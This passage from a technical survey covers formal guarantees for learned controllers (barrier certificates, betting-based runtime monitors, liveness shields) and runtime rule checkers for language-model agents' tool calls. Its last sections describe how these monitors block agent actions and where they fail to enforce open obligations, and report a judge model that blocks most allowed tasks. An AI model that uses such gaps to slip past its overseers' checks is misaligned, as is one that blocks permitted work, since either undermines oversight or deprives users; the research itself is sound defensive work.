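Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied this loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. Its state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. It must reach a square 0.7 metres wide around the target and obey a speed limit that gets lower as it approaches. The simulation is deterministic, so the certificate V has to fall at every step and not just on average. Its conditions are:

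- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, where α > β.
- Wherever V is at most β and the craft has not docked, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

The craft therefore never reaches an unsafe state, since V would have to rise above β. If V also has a lower bound, it can't keep falling forever, so the craft must dock.

The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30. The loop retrained both networks and verified them with the Marabou solver. Ordinary tests would not have been enough. Across 4,000 simulated runs, a controller with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 30% of them. Most controllers that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average, so a direct proof would have needed dozens of linked copies of the network.

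Mandal and colleagues ran the loop five times for each of several starting areas, limiting each run to 12 hours. They compared a standard certificate with a *filtered* one, which fixes V at −10 in the goal and at 1.2 in unsafe states, so the network only has to learn its values elsewhere.

| Largest starting distance in each direction | Standard certificate | Filtered certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 runs succeeded | succeeded |
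| 2 m | none | 5 of 5, in 2 hours on average |
| 3 m | none | some runs succeeded |
| 4 m or 5 m | none | none |

A chain of controllers, each with its own certificate, can cover larger areas. Each controller brings the craft into the area certified for the controller trained before it, and the one trained first completes the docking. A chain of five covered starting distances of up to 11 metres and took a little over 5.7 hours to train and verify.

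The proof guarantees that the craft will arrive, but possibly only after a very long time. In the study, β is 1 and ε is 0.0000001, so if V never goes below −10, the craft could take up to 110 million steps. The certificate also proves only that the craft docks once. Proving that it docks repeatedly would require showing that it always starts its next trip from a state that the certificates cover.

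If outcomes are random, the verifier must also average V over all possible next states. Researchers have trained neural supermartingales for reaching a goal, stability, and reaching a goal while avoiding danger. Abate and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, no method learned these supermartingales from data for LTL formulas in general. Abate says scalability is urgently needed and points to work that replaces the solver with statistical guarantees from the training samples. That would avoid the step that takes the most computation, but the result would no longer be a proof for every state.

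### When the building differs from the model

A certificate proves progress in a model of the environment, so the proof may not hold if the environment changes. If building work permanently closes the main corridor, the robot will wait in the hall forever, even though its certificate is still valid for the model in which the corridor is free half the time.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, published a way to detect this in October 2026. Their monitor watches a single run of the real system and tests whether W still falls as it should. One bad step proves nothing, because the certificate only requires a fall on average, so the monitor collects evidence by betting against the certificate:

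1. It starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1.
3. After the step, it calculates a score from the change in W. The score is positive if W fell by less than required and negative if it fell by more, and it is never below −1.
4. It multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score, and raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ.

As long as the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

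For the robot in the hall, W is 2 and should fall by 1 on average. The score is 1 if the corridor is blocked, because W stays at 2, and −1 if the robot docks, because W falls by 2. With a stake of one half, each blocked attempt multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.5. After the corridor closes, eight blocked attempts in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25.6 and set off the alarm. This log is strong evidence against the model behind the proof, although no finite log can refute GF dock.

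If the robot has already been running normally for a long time, a monitor that always bets half its wealth will have lost most of it. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore keep some capital in reserve and open new accounts during the run. They also prove a bound on the delay. If the average score is at least *r* at every step, no score exceeds 1, and an account with capital ρ stakes r/2 each time, the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − κ within

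(8/r²) · ln(1/(δρκ)) steps.

With ρ = 1 and δ = κ = 0.05, this is about 4,800 steps for an average score of 0.1, but about 480,000 for 0.01.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing the stake from past scores. One weights all retained scores equally, one favours recent scores, and one favours scores from nearby states. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 in which each method raised an alarm. Where at least half the runs raised one, it also gives the median delay in steps.

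| System and change | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

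In the building, the condition failed in some states, but W still fell enough on average over the whole run, so only the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm. The 5% weaker controller broke the condition at every step, but by so little that most runs ended without an alarm. The researchers also tested 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates under changed conditions. When they tested only whether W rose on average, the monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the other two in about 11%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a certificate still holds.

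An alarm also doesn't mean that the robot will fail. In another of the paper's examples, a robot moves towards its target in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. A slope makes slipping more likely, which breaks the certificate's condition. But if the robot slips 35% of the time at the steepest point, it still moves forward on average and is certain to arrive. The alarm shows only that the proof no longer applies, and the monitor doesn't change the robot's behaviour. Giacobbe and colleagues leave repairs after an alarm to future work.

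## Enforcing progress at run time

An alarm alone leaves the robot waiting in the hall. A *shield*, a component between the network and the motors, can change an action before the robot carries it out. If the shield by itself guarantees that the robot keeps docking, that guarantee holds whatever errors the network makes.

### Why a safe robot may never move

Most shields enforce safety. A program first finds the set of all states from which the robot can stay out of the stairwell forever. The shield then blocks any action that might lead out of this set. On the delivery robot's floor, it blocks only the narrow passage.

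Software now automates much of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool for small grid worlds. In one of them, an agent has to cross slippery ground to reach a goal without ending up in lava. A single command turns the grid into a formal model, and the tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching the lava. It does this calculation once, before training starts. The shield only guards against the lava, so the agent still has to learn the way to the goal.

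A safety shield does not stop a robot from waiting in the office forever, even when the shield is built to enforce GF dock, the requirement that the robot visit the dock infinitely often. The shield intervenes when an action could put the requirement out of reach, but waiting one more step never does, because the robot can still leave at the next step.

A fixed list of permitted actions can't express GF dock either. If the list includes waiting in the office, the robot may wait there forever. If the list omits waiting, it also excludes a robot that waits for a parcel and then leaves, even though that robot satisfies GF dock.

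### Templates for endless runs

Anand and colleagues solve this problem with *strategy templates*, which state how often a robot may or must use certain actions over an endless run. They call their shields STARs, short for Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields. A template has three parts:

- *Unsafe actions*, which the robot must never take.
- *Co-live actions*, which it may take only finitely often.
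- *Live groups*, which are sets of actions. If the robot is infinitely often in a place where a group's actions are available, it must take some action from that group infinitely often.

A template is *winning* if every policy that follows it meets the requirement. Both templates below are winning with probability one for the delivery robot.

| Part of the template | Dock again and again, avoid the stairwell | Eventually stay at the dock, avoid the stairwell |
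|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | narrow passage | narrow passage |
| Co-live actions | none | leaving the dock |
| Live groups | {leave the office}, {main corridor} | {leave the office}, {main corridor} |

The first template is winning. A robot that follows it can't stay in the office for ever, because it would then have to leave infinitely often. If it is in the hall infinitely often, it tries the main corridor infinitely often. Each try succeeds half the time, so it docks infinitely often with probability one. Otherwise, it eventually stays at the dock for ever, which also satisfies GF dock.

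The two live actions need separate groups. If they formed one group, a robot could follow the template by pacing between the office and the hall, since it would keep leaving the office without ever trying the corridor.

Existing algorithms compute templates from a graph of the possible transitions. If the formula needs memory, they use the graph of the product MDP. Some templates guarantee success on every possible run, but none can for the delivery robot, because people could block the corridor at every attempt.

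### Counting missed chances

The shield turns the template into a rule for single steps. For each live group, it counts the *missed chances*, which are the visits to the group's places since the robot last took one of its actions. The network supplies a probability P(a) for each action *a*, and the shield replaces it with a score:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0 |
| Co-live | P(a) − g × (number of times the robot has taken it in this state) |
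| In a live group | P(a) + g × (missed chances) |
| Any other | P(a) |

The user chooses the enforcement parameter *g*. The shield sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again.

Suppose the network in the office gives waiting a probability of 0.99 and leaving 0.01. With g = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the shield has this effect:

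| Missed chances | Score for waiting | Score for leaving | Final probability of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 190 | 0.99 | 19.01 | 1 |

At the first step, leaving falls below the threshold, so the robot waits. After that, leaving becomes more likely with every missed chance. The robot leaves after 5.2 steps on average, compared with 100 steps without the shield. If it were still there after 190 missed chances, waiting would fall below the threshold and the robot would have to leave. Once it leaves, the count of missed chances returns to zero.

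The rule also works on a network that always waits, because it adds to the probability of leaving instead of multiplying it. If θ is negligible, a robot running this network waits an average of about 125 steps at g = 0.0001 and about 1,250 at g = 0.000001.

In the hall, the shield gives the narrow passage a score of zero. If the network had put all its probability on the passage, no action would be left, so Anand and colleagues suggest first adding a small probability to every action. The count for the main corridor rises each time the robot visits the hall and doesn't take it, so it keeps rising even if the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the office.

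### What the proof assumes

Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy always follows its template. If the template is winning and the robot starts where the requirement is achievable, the robot meets the requirement whatever network is behind the shield. The proof does not depend on the network's values, training or size, so it still holds after the network changes, unlike the result of an exhaustive check.

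The proof needs a correct graph of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities. The graph lists every state, so this guarantee is available only for environments with few enough states to list. The shield also needs the robot's correct current state, or it will count the wrong chances.

A mistake in the graph can invalidate either half of the guarantee. If the graph omits the fall from the narrow passage, the template won't mark the passage as unsafe. If building work permanently closes the main corridor, the shield keeps sending the robot to a route that never opens. Anand and colleagues' method can mark a broken action as unsafe and adjust the template, but someone first has to detect the fault, perhaps with a monitor like the one for certificates. On the delivery robot's floor, marking the closed corridor as unsafe would leave no winning template, because the only other route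 runs along the stairs.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) presents a shield that responds to failed assumptions. It uses GR(1), a class of LTL formulas that require certain goals as long as the environment meets certain assumptions. An example is "if the corridor is free again and again, dock again and again". When an assumption fails, the shield changes the formula to keep its liveness goals achievable, and weakens the goals only when necessary. The assumption that the corridor is free again and again is itself a liveness property, so no finite log could prove that it had failed.

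Forced trips to the dock may make the robot lose some of the reward that its network would earn elsewhere. Anand and colleagues prove that the user can make the loss of discounted reward as small as they like by choosing *g* and θ suitably, provided the requirement is achievable from every state. For average reward, they also assume that the whole environment is an accepting end component. GF dock sets no deadline, so the shield can space the trips as far apart as necessary to keep the loss small. The user can change *g* while the robot is running, for example to send it to its charger urgently when the battery is low.

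### From grids to a lunar lander

Anand and colleagues tested STARs in three simulated environments. One is *FactoryBot*, the grid world where random actions rarely took the robot to a second region. With the shield, a larger *g* made the visits more frequent but reduced the reward. The effect was stronger on the 189 grids where the two regions were far apart than on the 194 where they were close.

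*Overcooked-AI*, a simulation of two cooks in a small kitchen, tested how large a graph the method can handle. The cooks had to keep producing soups that met extra recipe requirements. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour on a computer with 32 processor cores and up to 256 GB of memory. These graphs are of the same order of magnitude as the largest models that COOL-MC could check on a laptop, so computing a shield requires at least as long a list of states as checking does.

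In *LunarLander*, a network trained with PPO had learned to land a spacecraft safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad, whose position changed from run to run. The lander's state has eight dimensions. The graph for the shield contained only its horizontal and vertical position, on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, and assumed that every action moves the craft by exactly one cell. The researchers compared three versions on 200 random starts:

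| Version | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield kept the craft from leaving the area or touching down beside the pad, but it didn't steer the craft towards the pad. STARs kept the craft safe in the same way and also steered it towards the pad, and it landed sooner. The 87% figure depends on a good choice of *g*.

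This result is not proved, because the graph leaves out speed, tilt and everything else that determines where the craft goes next. The other 13% of runs show that the theorem doesn't apply. To prove something about a continuous system, the graph's approximation would have to include every transition that might happen when checking safety, so that it misses no danger, but only progress that the system can really make when checking liveness. Anand and colleagues describe finding such graphs as a challenge for future work.

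LunarLander also tests a single landing rather than a requirement to do something repeatedly. The result suggests that a rough model can greatly improve a network's behaviour, but it provides no evidence about endless runs.

### Override rules written by hand

Engineers often correct a network's outputs with simple *override rules*. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) gives an example from DeepRM, a system that assigns computing resources to jobs. Its network sometimes picks a job that doesn't exist, and a rule then changes the choice to "wait".

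Katz proposes two kinds of override rule for liveness. One blocks an action after the network has chosen it *n* times in a row, and the other blocks it with a small probability at every step. In both cases, the network's next-best action replaces it. Katz applies the counting rule to Custard, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data. If Custard's inputs and choice stay the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks that choice once. Custard must then use another rate, which may reveal unused capacity.

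Such a rule needs no graph of the environment, but it doesn't identify which actions make progress. If the robot has three ways of idling and the rule blocks one, the robot may just switch to another. Pacing between two rooms never triggers the Custard rule, because the inputs keep changing.

The same rule could even destroy a guarantee on the delivery robot's floor. Suppose the network always takes the main corridor, with the narrow passage as its second choice. People will eventually block the corridor ten times in a row. The rule then disables the corridor action, and the robot takes the passage. Over an endless run this happens again and again, so the probability that the robot follows its orders falls from one to zero. Preventing this would require a second rule that blocks the passage.

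Rules can also conflict. In another of Katz's examples, one rule forces a certain output for certain inputs, while another blocks that output after three uses in a row. If those inputs keep coming, the rules together block both of the network's outputs and the system stops. Katz therefore writes the rules in a form that a model checker can search for such deadlocks whenever someone adds a rule.

### Switching to a reliable policy

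A robot can also keep a reliable policy in reserve and use it often enough to meet a target. Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, do this during training, when the network may still be very bad. At the start of each episode, their method picks either a reliable policy for the task or a policy that is still learning to earn reward. It picks the reliable one with probability

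min(1, p_des / p_low),

where p_des is the success rate the user wants and p_low is a cautious estimate of the reliable policy's success rate. Even if the learning policy never succeeds, the overall success rate is then at least p_low × p_des / p_low = p_des.

For example, suppose the user wants a success rate of 0.7, and the reliable policy has succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes. The paper's formula, at its 99% confidence level, gives p_low = 0.86, so the robot has to use the reliable policy in 81% of episodes. After 9,500 successes in 10,000 episodes, p_low rises to 0.94 and the required share falls to 74%. The robot can use the remaining episodes for learning.

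The guarantee doesn't depend on the learner, which was a table in some tests and a neural network in others, but it requires the reliable policy to reach the target from every starting state. Lin and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions are possible and which are very likely, and they use this knowledge to construct the policy and prove a lower bound on its success rate. In one example on an 8-by-8 grid, their quick formula gave a lower bound of only 0.36, while a slower calculation gave 0.80 for the same starting state.

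The method covers only tasks with a time limit, such as collecting a parcel within 20 steps and delivering it within 20 more. Estimating a success rate requires each episode to end in success or failure, and an endless task never does.

For GF dock, a timer could switch policies within a single run. If the robot hasn't docked for 200 steps, a backup policy that always heads for the main corridor takes over until the robot docks. An exhaustive check can prove that the backup policy reaches the dock with probability one from the office and the hall. The robot then docks again and again whatever its network does, as long as a safety shield blocks the narrow passage while the network is in control.

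### Rules for language-model agents

Language models now act as agents that call tools, for example to issue refunds or edit files. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 check these calls against rules while the agent runs.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a money transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a chosen action or ask the model to examine its own plan. In tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. These results all concern harm the agent must avoid.

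*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks the order of an agent's calls. Its rules can include "confirm the customer's identity before opening an order" and "after opening a file, close it". Before each call, a solver checks whether at least one continuation of the session would satisfy all the rules. If none would, the model has to produce a different call. The researchers tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. With open-weight models, the average share of sessions that followed the rules was 38% without protection, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% should be expected, since the solver rejects any call that breaks a rule as written. Agents also completed more tasks with Agent-C in most comparisons.

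In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write their rules in a version of LTL for finite sequences and translate them into automata. They tested their system, ContrAgent, on seven kinds of customer service, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others.

| Protection | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
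|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model was as safe as ContrAgent but let the agent complete only about a quarter of its allowed tasks. ContrAgent avoided most of this loss. In healthcare tasks, completion still fell from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after the system blocked a call, although it was free to do so.

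Xiao and colleagues also describe ProbGuard, a 2025 system that estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when the estimate passes a threshold. ProbGuard, too, is concerned with avoiding harm rather than making progress.

### Obligations that stay open

Agent-C and ContrAgent can both express rules about the future, such as "after every refund, eventually send a confirmation". Neither can detect a violation of such a rule while the session is running, because the agent could still send the confirmation later. The table shows which requirements a monitor can settle from a log alone.

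| Requirement | Can a log prove that it holds? | Can a log prove that it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the stairwell | no | yes |
| Eventually dock | yes | no |
| Dock again and again | no | no |
| Eventually confirm every refund | no | no |
| Dock within 200 steps | yes | yes |
| Confirm every refund in the next action | no | yes |

A monitor that also has a correct map of the building can report that a robot in the stairwell will never dock. It still can't report this for a robot waiting in the office, because that robot could leave.

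A deadline sets a point at which the monitor can act. If the rule says that the confirmation must be the agent's next action, ContrAgent requests it and rejects every other call. But it can't make the model produce the confirmation. If the agent keeps proposing other calls, the session may end with the customer still waiting.

For rules without a deadline, the end of the session serves as one. ContrAgent then reminds the agent of every open obligation and records a failure if the agent ignores the reminder. In Agent-C, the solver checks whether the session may end. If a required call is missing, the system can end the session with an error. Kamath and colleagues' proof covers only sessions that end without an error, so it ensures that no session counts as successful with a file still open, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent closes the file. AgentSpec has a trigger for the end of a task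 and a response that runs a chosen action, so a rule could in principle carry out a missing step itself.

None of these checks helps with an agent that runs indefinitely, because its session never ends. An agent that opens a file and never closes it would comply with Agent-C's rule at every step. The user could set a deadline, such as 50 actions to close each file, but this replaces the liveness requirement with a safety requirement.

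STARs make an overdue action more likely with each missed chance, but none of the three systems does this. Adding such a rule to an agent's tool calls would be simple, but proving that it leads to the goal would require a graph of everything the tools, websites and users might do next.
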